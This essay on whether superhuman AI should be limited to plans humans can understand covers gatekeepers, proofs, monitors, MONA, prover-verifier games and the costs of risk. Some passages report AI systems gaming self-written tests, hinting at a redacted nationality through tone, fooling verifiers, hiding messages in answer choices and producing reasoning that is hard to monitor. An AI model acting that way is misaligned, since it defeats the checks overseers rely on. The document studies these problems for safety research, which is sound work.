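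They could easily miss it, because an omission is harder to notice than an error. A pharmacologist can check every equation in the model and find them all correct without realising that one is missing. Ammann's programme is looking for tools that show auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A tool that listed common drugs whose effects the model ignored might well have caught this omission.

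Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should ideally be understandable, but they accept that models of human behaviour may involve a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. If the agency chose a more accurate model that nobody could read, people would understand neither the plan nor the grounds for calling it safe. They would be relying on the accuracy of the model's past predictions, much as they would rely on an AI's track record.

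### Proofs, gatekeepers and estimates

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed one of the most ambitious versions in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their proofs would cover hardware as well as software, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips. Each sensor, memory device and processor would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and engineers would combine these parts into larger systems with proofs of their own. Where possible, ordinary programs that people can verify would replace neural networks.

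Proof is attractive because intelligence doesn't help an AI do the mathematically impossible, though it may help the AI find a false assumption in the proof. Some of the proposed products need only modest assumptions. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require a model of the whole body.

Dalrymple's own design puts a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world that lets through only outputs that pass the check. In continuous work such as running a power grid, the system could have a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup. The monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and the backup takes over if they diverge. The proof then has to show only that the main controller never puts the grid in a state the backup can't recover from.

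A monitor is still useful for a plan that is guaranteed to be safe, just as smoke alarms are useful in buildings designed not to burn. Critics have objected that nobody who believed in the guarantee would bother with a monitor, which is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed". A monitor would probably let the agency stop Plan B after dozens of kidney injuries instead of 1,000. It would help much less with Plan C, because repealing the new trade rules would not bring back a farmer's lost customers.

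Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would rely on an estimate of risk instead of a proof of safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will do harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

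The estimate is an average over theories, with more weight on the likelier ones:

P(harm | plan, data) = Σ P(harm | plan, T) × P(T | data)

Suppose the Scientist AI has three theories about the molecule:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Risk to a patient if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The molecule affects only bacteria | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| It also blocks a liver enzyme | 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
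| It also damages heart muscle | 1% | 1 in 50 |

The total risk is about 1 in 4,800, and about 95% of it comes from the least likely theory. With a limit of one in a million, the guardrail would block the drug, even though it is safe enough under the most likely theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues explored a more cautious method, which uses a pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If a theory with a 1% chance of being true counts as plausible, the agency would have to treat the risk as 1 in 50.

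This deals with doubts about the world model more openly than a proof based on a single model. The estimate can still be badly wrong if the true explanation is missing from the list, or if the AI assigns the wrong probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. They hope that more computation will bring the estimates closer to the right probabilities, and that researchers can steer the AI towards theories people can inspect.

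The agency could test whether actions rated at a 1% risk went wrong about 1% of the time, but it would need millions of cases to test a rating of one in a million. If people couldn't inspect the theories either, they would have to trust the Scientist AI a great deal, and this version would be the furthest from the understandability rule.

### What ARIA has paid for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple started. The work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

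The original plan was for mathematicians to develop languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, and other teams would use the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a list of its projects and funding calls. The list includes 22 projects on the theory. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

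ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part that autumn. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants.

ARIA later dropped a planned round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had aimed to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. This assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says events have proved false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes governments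 will impose the much stricter understandability rule.

The programme has produced mathematical groundwork and some early applied work, but ARIA's page describes no working gatekeeper. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and is now testing uses with companies. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to protect code on millions of Android devices.

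Software is a sensible place to start, because proofs have already worked there. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) reports that a US defence research programme built formally verified flight software between 2012 and 2017, including for a crewed helicopter, and that expert attackers could not break it. The obstacle was labour, since engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, a rate of about 344 lines per person per year.

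AI is making such proofs easier to produce. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose models had to write code and prove that it met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean.

ARIA still plans to hire a team of attackers. It warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the designers may not have thought of every kind of attack, and that their assumptions may fail in use. Engineers will build and verify for six weeks, and the attackers will then have a week to break the result. According to the call, purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even a flawless proof about the software would not prevent the rest, which comes from attacks that rely on methods such as tricking employees or tampering with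 suppliers.

### Can anyone model a body or an economy?

Software is also unusually easy to model because people designed it, unlike the human body or the grain market. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about the physical world would require models and measurements far more detailed than anyone has. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, somebody might have to simulate an entire body, molecule by molecule.

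Defenders reply that a model can leave out most details as long as everything it includes is true. To show that a virus can't infect people, they say, researchers need only show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. They don't have to predict how often a patient would cough. But the same test would forbid some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells.

The agency could treat the enzyme in the same way. Its model could allow the molecule to slow any liver enzyme by any amount, and the proof would have to hold in every case. The proof would then fail for patients on the cholesterol drug, and the agency could exclude them. But this works only if the modellers realise that the molecule might affect enzymes.

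For Plan C, the model would have to cover droughts, wars, smuggling, new pests and changes of government. A model that covered them all would probably predict such a wide range of outcomes that nobody could prove any plan safe, even one that kept the current trade rules. If the factors that are hard to model were left out, the proof would give little assurance that the plan was safe. Critics doubt that anyone can find a useful model between these extremes, and they are probably right for a plan this large.

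Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, it must be able to predict the world accurately. So if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models are possible too.

This shows at most that the AI could have such a model. The agency needs one that people can audit, and an accurate model inside an AI may be as incomprehensible as Plan C. If the AI wrote out a simpler version, the AI could leave out the interaction it meant to exploit. Defenders therefore want specialised AI systems to help people write the models without taking over the job.

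They also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can criticise them. That is an advantage over a reviewer's hunch. But officials may remember the "one in a million" figure and forget the assumptions behind it.

### Putting harm into a formula

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people will disagree about borderline cases. A specification can use a measurable substitute instead, but an AI that searches hard for plans that pass may find one that meets the substitute and still causes harm. If the agency forbids injuries within 90 days, the AI may choose a molecule that starts causing injuries on day 100. It might do this without intending any harm, just by looking for the most powerful antibiotic that passes.

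Defenders answer that the agency doesn't have to define everything people value. It can list conditions that the plan must never bring about and draw the boundaries cautiously, as toxicologists do when they set a safe dose well below the smallest dose known to cause injury. The agency could also require the plan to satisfy several specifications and use other AI systems to look for cases where those specifications conflict.

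This is a good answer for Plan B, where most people agree on what counts as an injury. For Plan C, the specification would have to set how many farms may close to save how many patients, and mathematics can't settle that. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks, and her programme is studying ways to combine their preferences. The farmer could then argue about the limits on his losses before the AI looked for a plan, although he still wouldn't know why the plan took his market.

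### People inside the model

Even Plan B depends on what people do, because patients forget tablets and then take two. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can include a set of possible behaviours, without estimating how likely each one is, and that the proof should cover them all. The agency's model could include patients who skip any number of doses or double any of them. If the molecule is still safe in every case, the agency doesn't need to predict how patients will forget.

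The problem is harder if a powerful AI can work out how to manipulate the people who read its answers. Critics have asked what a cautious but true model of human psychology would look like, and how anyone would write a specification against exploiting that psychology. If the model allowed for every possible human response to a message, no message could be proved safe.

Defenders mostly answer by restricting what the AI can send. The AI might hide a message in its choice among several acceptable answers. If 1,024 molecules would all pass, its choice can carry 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The agency could therefore demand a proof that only one answer fits the request. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

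This could work for a request such as "the smallest molecule on this list that meets the specification", with a rule for breaking ties, but it won't work for a conversation, a political speech or a lesson in pharmacology. It also does nothing about the effects of the answer itself, since Plan C might be the only plan that fits the request and still set neighbouring countries against each other.

### How much work can people specify?

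Some critics complain that advocates of guaranteed safe AI point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether it is feasible, but say that people need rigorous guarantees for AI in general when asked why it matters. These critics would like an estimate of how much economically valuable work the approach could cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues give examples that vary enormously in difficulty. At the easy end, an AI could translate a program from one language to another, with a proof that both versions behave alike. At the hard end, a "climate agent" would propose ways to stabilise the climate that verifiably leave ecosystems healthy, which seems at least as hard to model as Plan C.

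Defenders have since narrowed their claims. They don't expect the method to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and they consider it a poor fit where much depends on what particular individuals do. They expect it to work for electricity grids, supply chains and parts of research, and they argue that many narrow applications could add up to a broad one. Ammann thinks that balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials with safety guarantees could each bring benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet answered the critics' question by measuring what share of the economy the method could cover.

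### Would the requirement ever end?

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe if they exceed some threshold of risk or capability, and set no end date for this requirement. Regulators have similarly certified aircraft for decades, and hardly anyone expects them to stop. Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to giving a reason for a permanent requirement, since they argue that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI at or above the human level. But they want people to keep demanding proofs, which people could do without ever understanding the plans.

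The 2024 paper proposed a general solution, including for AI more intelligent than people. Some of its defenders now aim only at AI systems within a limited range of capabilities. The weakest systems in that range are somewhat stronger than those that could greatly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm. The strongest are not quite able to discover and exploit new laws of physics by computation alone. An AI above the range might use an effect that no human model contains, and the proof would fail for the same reason as the one that omitted the enzyme. These defenders don't claim that their method would work for the most capable superhuman AI, so they offer no permanent arrangement for it.

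Within the band, a permanent requirement could be combined with short-term permissions. One suggestion is to let an AI system operate for a fixed period and shut it down unless somebody proves that it is safe to continue. The agency could approve Plan B for a year at a time and improve the model with each year's data. Yearly approval would suit Plan C less well, because stopping halfway could do more damage than finishing.

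The requirement would also allow more plans as models improved. If the agency rejected Plan B in 2026 because its model of the liver was too crude, it might approve the same molecule in 2040 under the same limit on risk, even if nobody could yet explain how it worked.

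## How much benefit lies beyond human understanding

Under the understandability rule, the health agency could not use the molecule in Plan B until somebody explained it, however good the proof of its safety. How much people lose by waiting depends on whether the explanation takes an afternoon, takes decades or never comes. The benefits a superhuman AI could find therefore fall into three groups:

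- Benefits people could understand once shown. Plan A, the drug sequence, is one, and the rule costs almost nothing there.
- Benefits people could understand after long study. The rule delays these, and people who die of the infection in the meantime bear the cost.
- Benefits people could never understand, whatever help they had. A permanent restriction gives these up for good.

People may need long study to understand Plan B, and they may never understand Plan C, the farming and trade rules. But nobody can be sure that a plan belongs in the third group, because even after 30 years of readers failing to understand it, the next one might succeed.

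### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They represented each concept as a direction in the numbers AlphaZero computes when it evaluates a position. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a simple direction that separated the two. They kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped the 27.1% of the remaining concepts that did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human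 games, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the study reported in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). They were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations, but with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

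| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, inviting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

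Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers, so the players may have improved because the later puzzles were easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves in general. The scores may also understate what the players learned, since in the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

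The experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers tested only concepts that a machine had already learned from examples. It also doesn't show that the discarded 97.6% is beyond human reach, since many of the original candidates were ideas people already knew or applied to a single position. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but it has a good deal in common with human players. Researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its internal numbers, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

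### How Go players changed after 2016

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, at the board game Go. Other superhuman programs followed within about a year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021.

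They judged each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program, which estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move it rated best. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the best move would have left a player with a 50% chance of winning and her own move left her with 47%, she scores 97.

The quality of players' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs, a move that took a game into a sequence nobody had played was about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap shrank to about 0.09 points, because these new moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6.

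Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain why professional players improved. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves got better too. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred moves. Moves after the 20th improved as well, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent.

A before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though the timing makes it likely. Better play also doesn't prove that players could explain their moves, because a professional may have absorbed a pattern she can't put into words. That kind of understanding wouldn't satisfy a strict version of the rule.

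When AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder and saw that it was brilliant only after the game, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues recount in *MONA* (2025). If AlphaGo had needed them to understand the move first, they would probably have rejected it. Limiting AI to actions humans understand could therefore slow the growth of human understanding, unless people can watch an AI try strange ideas somewhere harmless, such as on a Go board. A simulated patient might also work, if the simulation were accurate enough.

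### From board games to medicine and policy

Chess and Go have fixed rules and an undisputed result, and a game ends within hours or days. A program can play millions of practice games against itself. Everyone also knows that AlphaZero was trained to win, so the grandmaster never had to wonder whether the bishop move had some other, harmful purpose.

The agency has none of these advantages. Some side effects of a drug take years to appear, and people disagree about what would count as success for a trade policy. Asimov Press points out that a stronger chess engine can't change how the pieces move, whereas a scientific AI could change the basic concepts people use to describe the world. Germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics did this, and such transitions took generations. These examples suggest that people can learn even very unfamiliar ideas, but so slowly that a great many people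 would die because of the delay.

Teaching would be harder too. The grandmasters learned each concept from four positions with known answers. An AI could perhaps teach a chemist about Plan B similarly, by showing her a series of molecules that work on the same principle and letting her predict what the next one does. For Plan C, it would have no solved examples to show.

Even in chess, people have learned from computers but have not kept up with them. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers, but Asimov Press argues that a human partner added nothing after AlphaZero. A program that had to wait until its partner understood each move would presumably lose to one that could move freely.

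### What checkable answers cost

A few experiments have measured how much performance AI loses when it must stay understandable to humans. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

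The researchers then trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In one role, the larger model tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the other it tried to fool the verifier with wrong ones. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution.

The honest solutions ended up as easy for people to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, at 60% versus 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

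The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak models whose solutions were hard to read. Poor settings may explain this failure, but the researchers also suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check solutions. If so, people might be unable to check the work of an AI far more capable than they are, although nobody knows which of these ratios, if any, resembles that gap.

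Kim and Lee found a way to make a model's solutions easier to check with almost no loss of accuracy. They trained one model only to find correct answers and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The first model got 57.0% of problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9%. A model they trained with a method close to the older one got 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow.

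If this works for harder problems, an AI could search without restriction and explain afterwards. The explanation wouldn't have to match how the first model found its answer. That doesn't matter in mathematics, where a valid argument is enough, but it might matter a great deal for Plan C, because the translator could give respectable reasons for a measure that the planner included for a different reason.

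Both experiments used problems that most adults could solve themselves. They measured what is lost by getting a model to write clearly, and that loss falls entirely within the first group of benefits. They don't show how much people would lose by giving up answers that nobody could follow.

### What is lost by approving each step

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a restriction closer to the understandability rule. Developers often train an AI by reinforcement learning, in which it learns to take actions that bring it the most reward over time. It may therefore learn a first step whose purpose nobody can see, because the payoff comes later. Under their method, MONA, the AI's reward for a step is:

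reward = immediate result + overseer's estimate of the step's future usefulness

The estimate depends on what the overseer expects, not on what happens later, so the AI has no incentive to learn a strategy whose advantages the overseer can't foresee.

In one experiment, an AI wrote its own checks for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write checks that were too easy, so its programs scored high on them but were bad. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own checks but did better on tests it had not written.

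In another test, an AI had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide from the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the test so that nationality perfectly predicted the "right" decision. With ordinary training, the AI learned to hint at the nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, and cast doubt on identical finances when the applicant was English. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

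MONA scored lower in both tests, but the extra points it missed came from cheating. Some of the benefits an unrestricted AI appears to offer the agency could also come from cheating. If officials judged Plan C by the number of reported infections, for example, the AI might do well partly by making infections harder to report.

MONA also has a drawback. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it would make a move like AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, because the move's value surprised the experts. They don't estimate how much would be lost. Letting the overseer see results before approving a step might recover such moves, but when the researchers based approval on simulated outcomes in the loan test, the AI went back to hinting at nationality. Learning from outcomes is safe in Go because a player can't fake the final score.

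MONA's developers don't propose it as a permanent limit, and they advised against using it on the systems of 2025, which they thought had limited capacity for harm. They see it as one way to trade some brilliance for better evidence that an AI's actions are beneficial.

### Reasoning that is getting harder to read

One easy way to understand an AI's plan is to read the reasoning it wrote while making it. According to Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in September that monitoring this reasoning is gradually becoming less effective. Mowshowitz found it alarming that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, is hard to monitor.

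*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several suspected reasons that a model's written reasoning becomes harder to monitor. The model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, developers may put pressure on the written reasoning by training the model against a monitor, or a grader may see the reasoning by accident. The paper adds another cause, training rewards that don't quite match what developers want.

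An AI with unreadable reasoning can still write out Plan A clearly, but specialists would have to reconstruct why it chose each drug. Some plans that people could have understood at once would therefore need long study. Developers can keep the reasoning readable by avoiding methods that obscure it, but their models may then be less capable.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

How much people would lose by limiting AI to actions they understand depends on how well they can judge plans they could not have made. Eliezer Yudkowsky was very pessimistic about this in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thought people can't tell by inspecting an AI's output whether its effects will be good, because those effects depend on a huge world that people only partly know. A plan that people could not have made relies on things they don't know, so they are badly placed to work out all its results. He concluded that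 no output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world. By saving the world, he meant something as drastic as preventing everyone else from building dangerous AI, which is much more than curing one infection.

Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in research and development, checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. Work such as that of Kirchner and colleagues relies on the same assumption. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky was defending a permanent restriction.

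The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a plan can be much easier to check than to invent and still be too hard for people to check. If people would need 10,000 years to invent a plan and 1% of that time to check it, checking would take a century.

People can also miss a flaw in something they use every day. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the example of portable air conditioners with a single hose. They blow indoor air out of the window, which draws warm outdoor air in through gaps in the house. Buyers feel the cold air and leave good reviews because they don't know to look for the warm air.

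Plan A fits Christiano's view well. If the agency has 20 suitable drugs, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 ways to give four of them in order. The AI had to search among these, so the specialist has to read only the one it chose. She could still be tricked, for example if the last drug is one that hospitals need to keep in reserve, but she knows enough about the subject to have a fair chance of noticing.

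The contrast is even greater with Plan B. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, and the agency has to test only one. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to let people use Plan B after a proof and clinical trials, even if nobody can explain the molecule. Yudkowsky's worry applies to any harm that both the proof and the trials would miss.

Plan C is the most favourable case for Yudkowsky. To check it, people would have to predict how dozens of countries would respond to one another for years, which is most of the work of inventing the plan. They might reject a bad version, since they would need to find only one fatal mistake. If they found none, they would have learned little, because they don't know what mistakes to look for.

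So people would probably lose the least benefit under the rule for plans like the drug sequence, which they can both check and understand. For plans like the molecule, much of the loss comes from requiring understanding when a check might be enough. For plans like the trade rules, people would have no good check to replace the rule, so dropping it would not let them get the benefit safely.

### How large the third group is

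Chess provides a small example of correct actions that nobody can explain. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them a player can force checkmate in 549 moves. The calculation proves that each move is correct, but grandmasters who play through the sequence can't say what most of the moves achieve.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect that some things have no explanation a person could hold in mind. Suppose a complete set of instructions is a string of n zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ such strings but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ descriptions that are more than 20 digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by that much. Nearly all sufficiently long sets of instructions therefore have no complete description short enough for a person to grasp.

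This doesn't show that any cure is like that. Useful plans, unlike random strings, work through regularities in nature, and people have been very good at finding short descriptions of those regularities. Even the 549-move checkmate may follow a principle that somebody will discover.

The evidence from chess and Go shows that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows, and that experts can sometimes do it quickly, but it isn't enough to estimate what share people can learn. Even if the 13 chess concepts had been a random sample of AlphaZero's ideas, improvement on 8 of them would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 32% to 86%. The share of benefits could also differ from the share of ideas, because one plan that nobody can understand might save more lives than a thousand understandable ones.

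For medicine and policy, any figure for the third group is conjecture. One reason to expect it to be large is how much the economy and the body depend on interactions too numerous to track. Better teaching, AI translators and the long history of strange ideas becoming ordinary are reasons to expect it to be small. Neither side can settle the matter by naming a plan that nobody understands yet.

The agency could at least measure how long people take to understand the plans it rejects. If it kept every rejected plan and recorded when somebody first explained it, after 20 years it would know how many had taken one year, five years or fifteen. The plans still unexplained would include those that need more time and any that people can never understand.

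## Weighing a permanent loss against a permanent risk

Nobody knows how much benefit lies beyond human understanding, but people can work out how much there would have to be to justify a given risk. Give a catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent rule by a hostile AI, a value of 0. Give the best future without the understandability rule a value of 100, and call the value of the future under the rule R. If people lift the rule and face a probability p of catastrophe, the expected value is (1 − p) × 100. That is more than R only if:

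p < (100 − R) / 100

Lifting the rule is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is below 10% when R is 90, or below 90% when R is 10. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a superhuman AI is and still disagree about the rule, because one thinks we would lose much more by keeping it.

These numbers measure a person's preferences, not money or years of life. R is 90 for someone who would be just as happy with the restricted future for certain as with a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of catastrophe. She has to choose R herself, and the formula only converts it into the largest risk she should accept to escape the restricted future. If she expects most useful plans to resemble Plan A, the drug sequence that specialists can follow, she will set R close to 100.

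### What the simple comparison leaves out

The restricted future has dangers too. An article in *Persuasion* opposing a treaty to ban superintelligence argues that hampering AI could deprive people of tools against pandemics, asteroids and runaway climate change. Suppose the restricted future would be worth 90 but has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that an unrestricted AI would have prevented. Its expected value is then 81, and the break-even risk rises from 10% to 19%. A restricted AI could also cause a catastrophe through a plan that people only thought they understood, which would also lower R.

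On the other side, people who lift the rule and avoid catastrophe may still get less than 100, the value of the best unrestricted future. If they can expect only 95, and R is 90, the break-even risk is about 5%.

The formula also treats the danger as a one-time risk. If an unrestricted AI carried a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe every year, the total risk would pass 10% after about 105 years. A catastrophe in the hundredth year would be less bad than one in the first, because it would follow a century of benefits, but a small risk that never ends can still add up to the whole allowance.

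The break-even risk also depends on when the benefits arrive. Economists often discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Suppose R is 90 in today's terms, the danger is immediate, and the extra 10 points arrive in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, those 10 points are worth about 2.3 today, and the break-even risk falls from 10% to about 2.5%.

Finally, the formula leaves out who bears the risk. Suppose lifting the rule would give every survivor another 20 years of life. Someone with 10 years left could expect to live longer if the chance of dying in a catastrophe was below 67%, but someone with 60 years left could expect to live longer only if the chance was below 25%. People in countries that had no say in the decision would run the same risk as everyone else.

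### Wealth, longer lives and the acceptable risk

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for what AI might bring. He later published the work in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the fuller of the working paper's two models, society takes a one-time risk when it adopts AI, and should do so only if the risk is below:

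1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

This is the break-even formula again, with R equal to 100 times the ratio in brackets. Jones assumed that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma), which also measures aversion to risk. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. If γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume.

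Jones set the scale by assuming that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000 against $40,000. With γ at 2, a person who consumes c times as much as the average American today has a well-being of 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 at today's average and 6.9 at ten times that, and it approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. The average American is therefore already at six-sevenths of the upper limit.

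The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting under different assumptions about AI.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%. Such wealth would raise well-being from six-sevenths of its maximum to the maximum, but over time ordinary growth would have supplied about half of that gain. Longer lives have a much bigger effect. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200, and raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life, so people can trade one directly against the other, whereas extra consumption soon adds little to well-being.

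Under the understandability rule, then, the kind of benefit people give up matters more than the amount. R is probably in the nineties if the plans nobody can follow would mainly make people richer, but it could be nearer 70 if they include the only treatments that would double the human lifespan. However, Jones compares having AI with not having it, and under the rule people would keep all the benefits they could understand. If those provided half the welfare gain, the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to 14.5%.

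Some of the results are very sensitive to the inputs. In a simpler model, Jones let society choose how many years to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. With γ at 1 and a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would multiply consumption by 55 but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, it shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones says he made up both figures for illustration, and nobody has measured values to replace them.

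Lowering the discount rate can also raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones reduced it until future generations counted almost as much as the present one. With infinite wealth, γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%. I put little weight on the 91%, because at that discount rate, halving deaths makes the model add up welfare over a period about 11 times as long, and a slightly different discount rate would give a very different figure.

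Jones points out that his models leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added it in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. He corrected an error in his code in August 2025 and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

### People alive today

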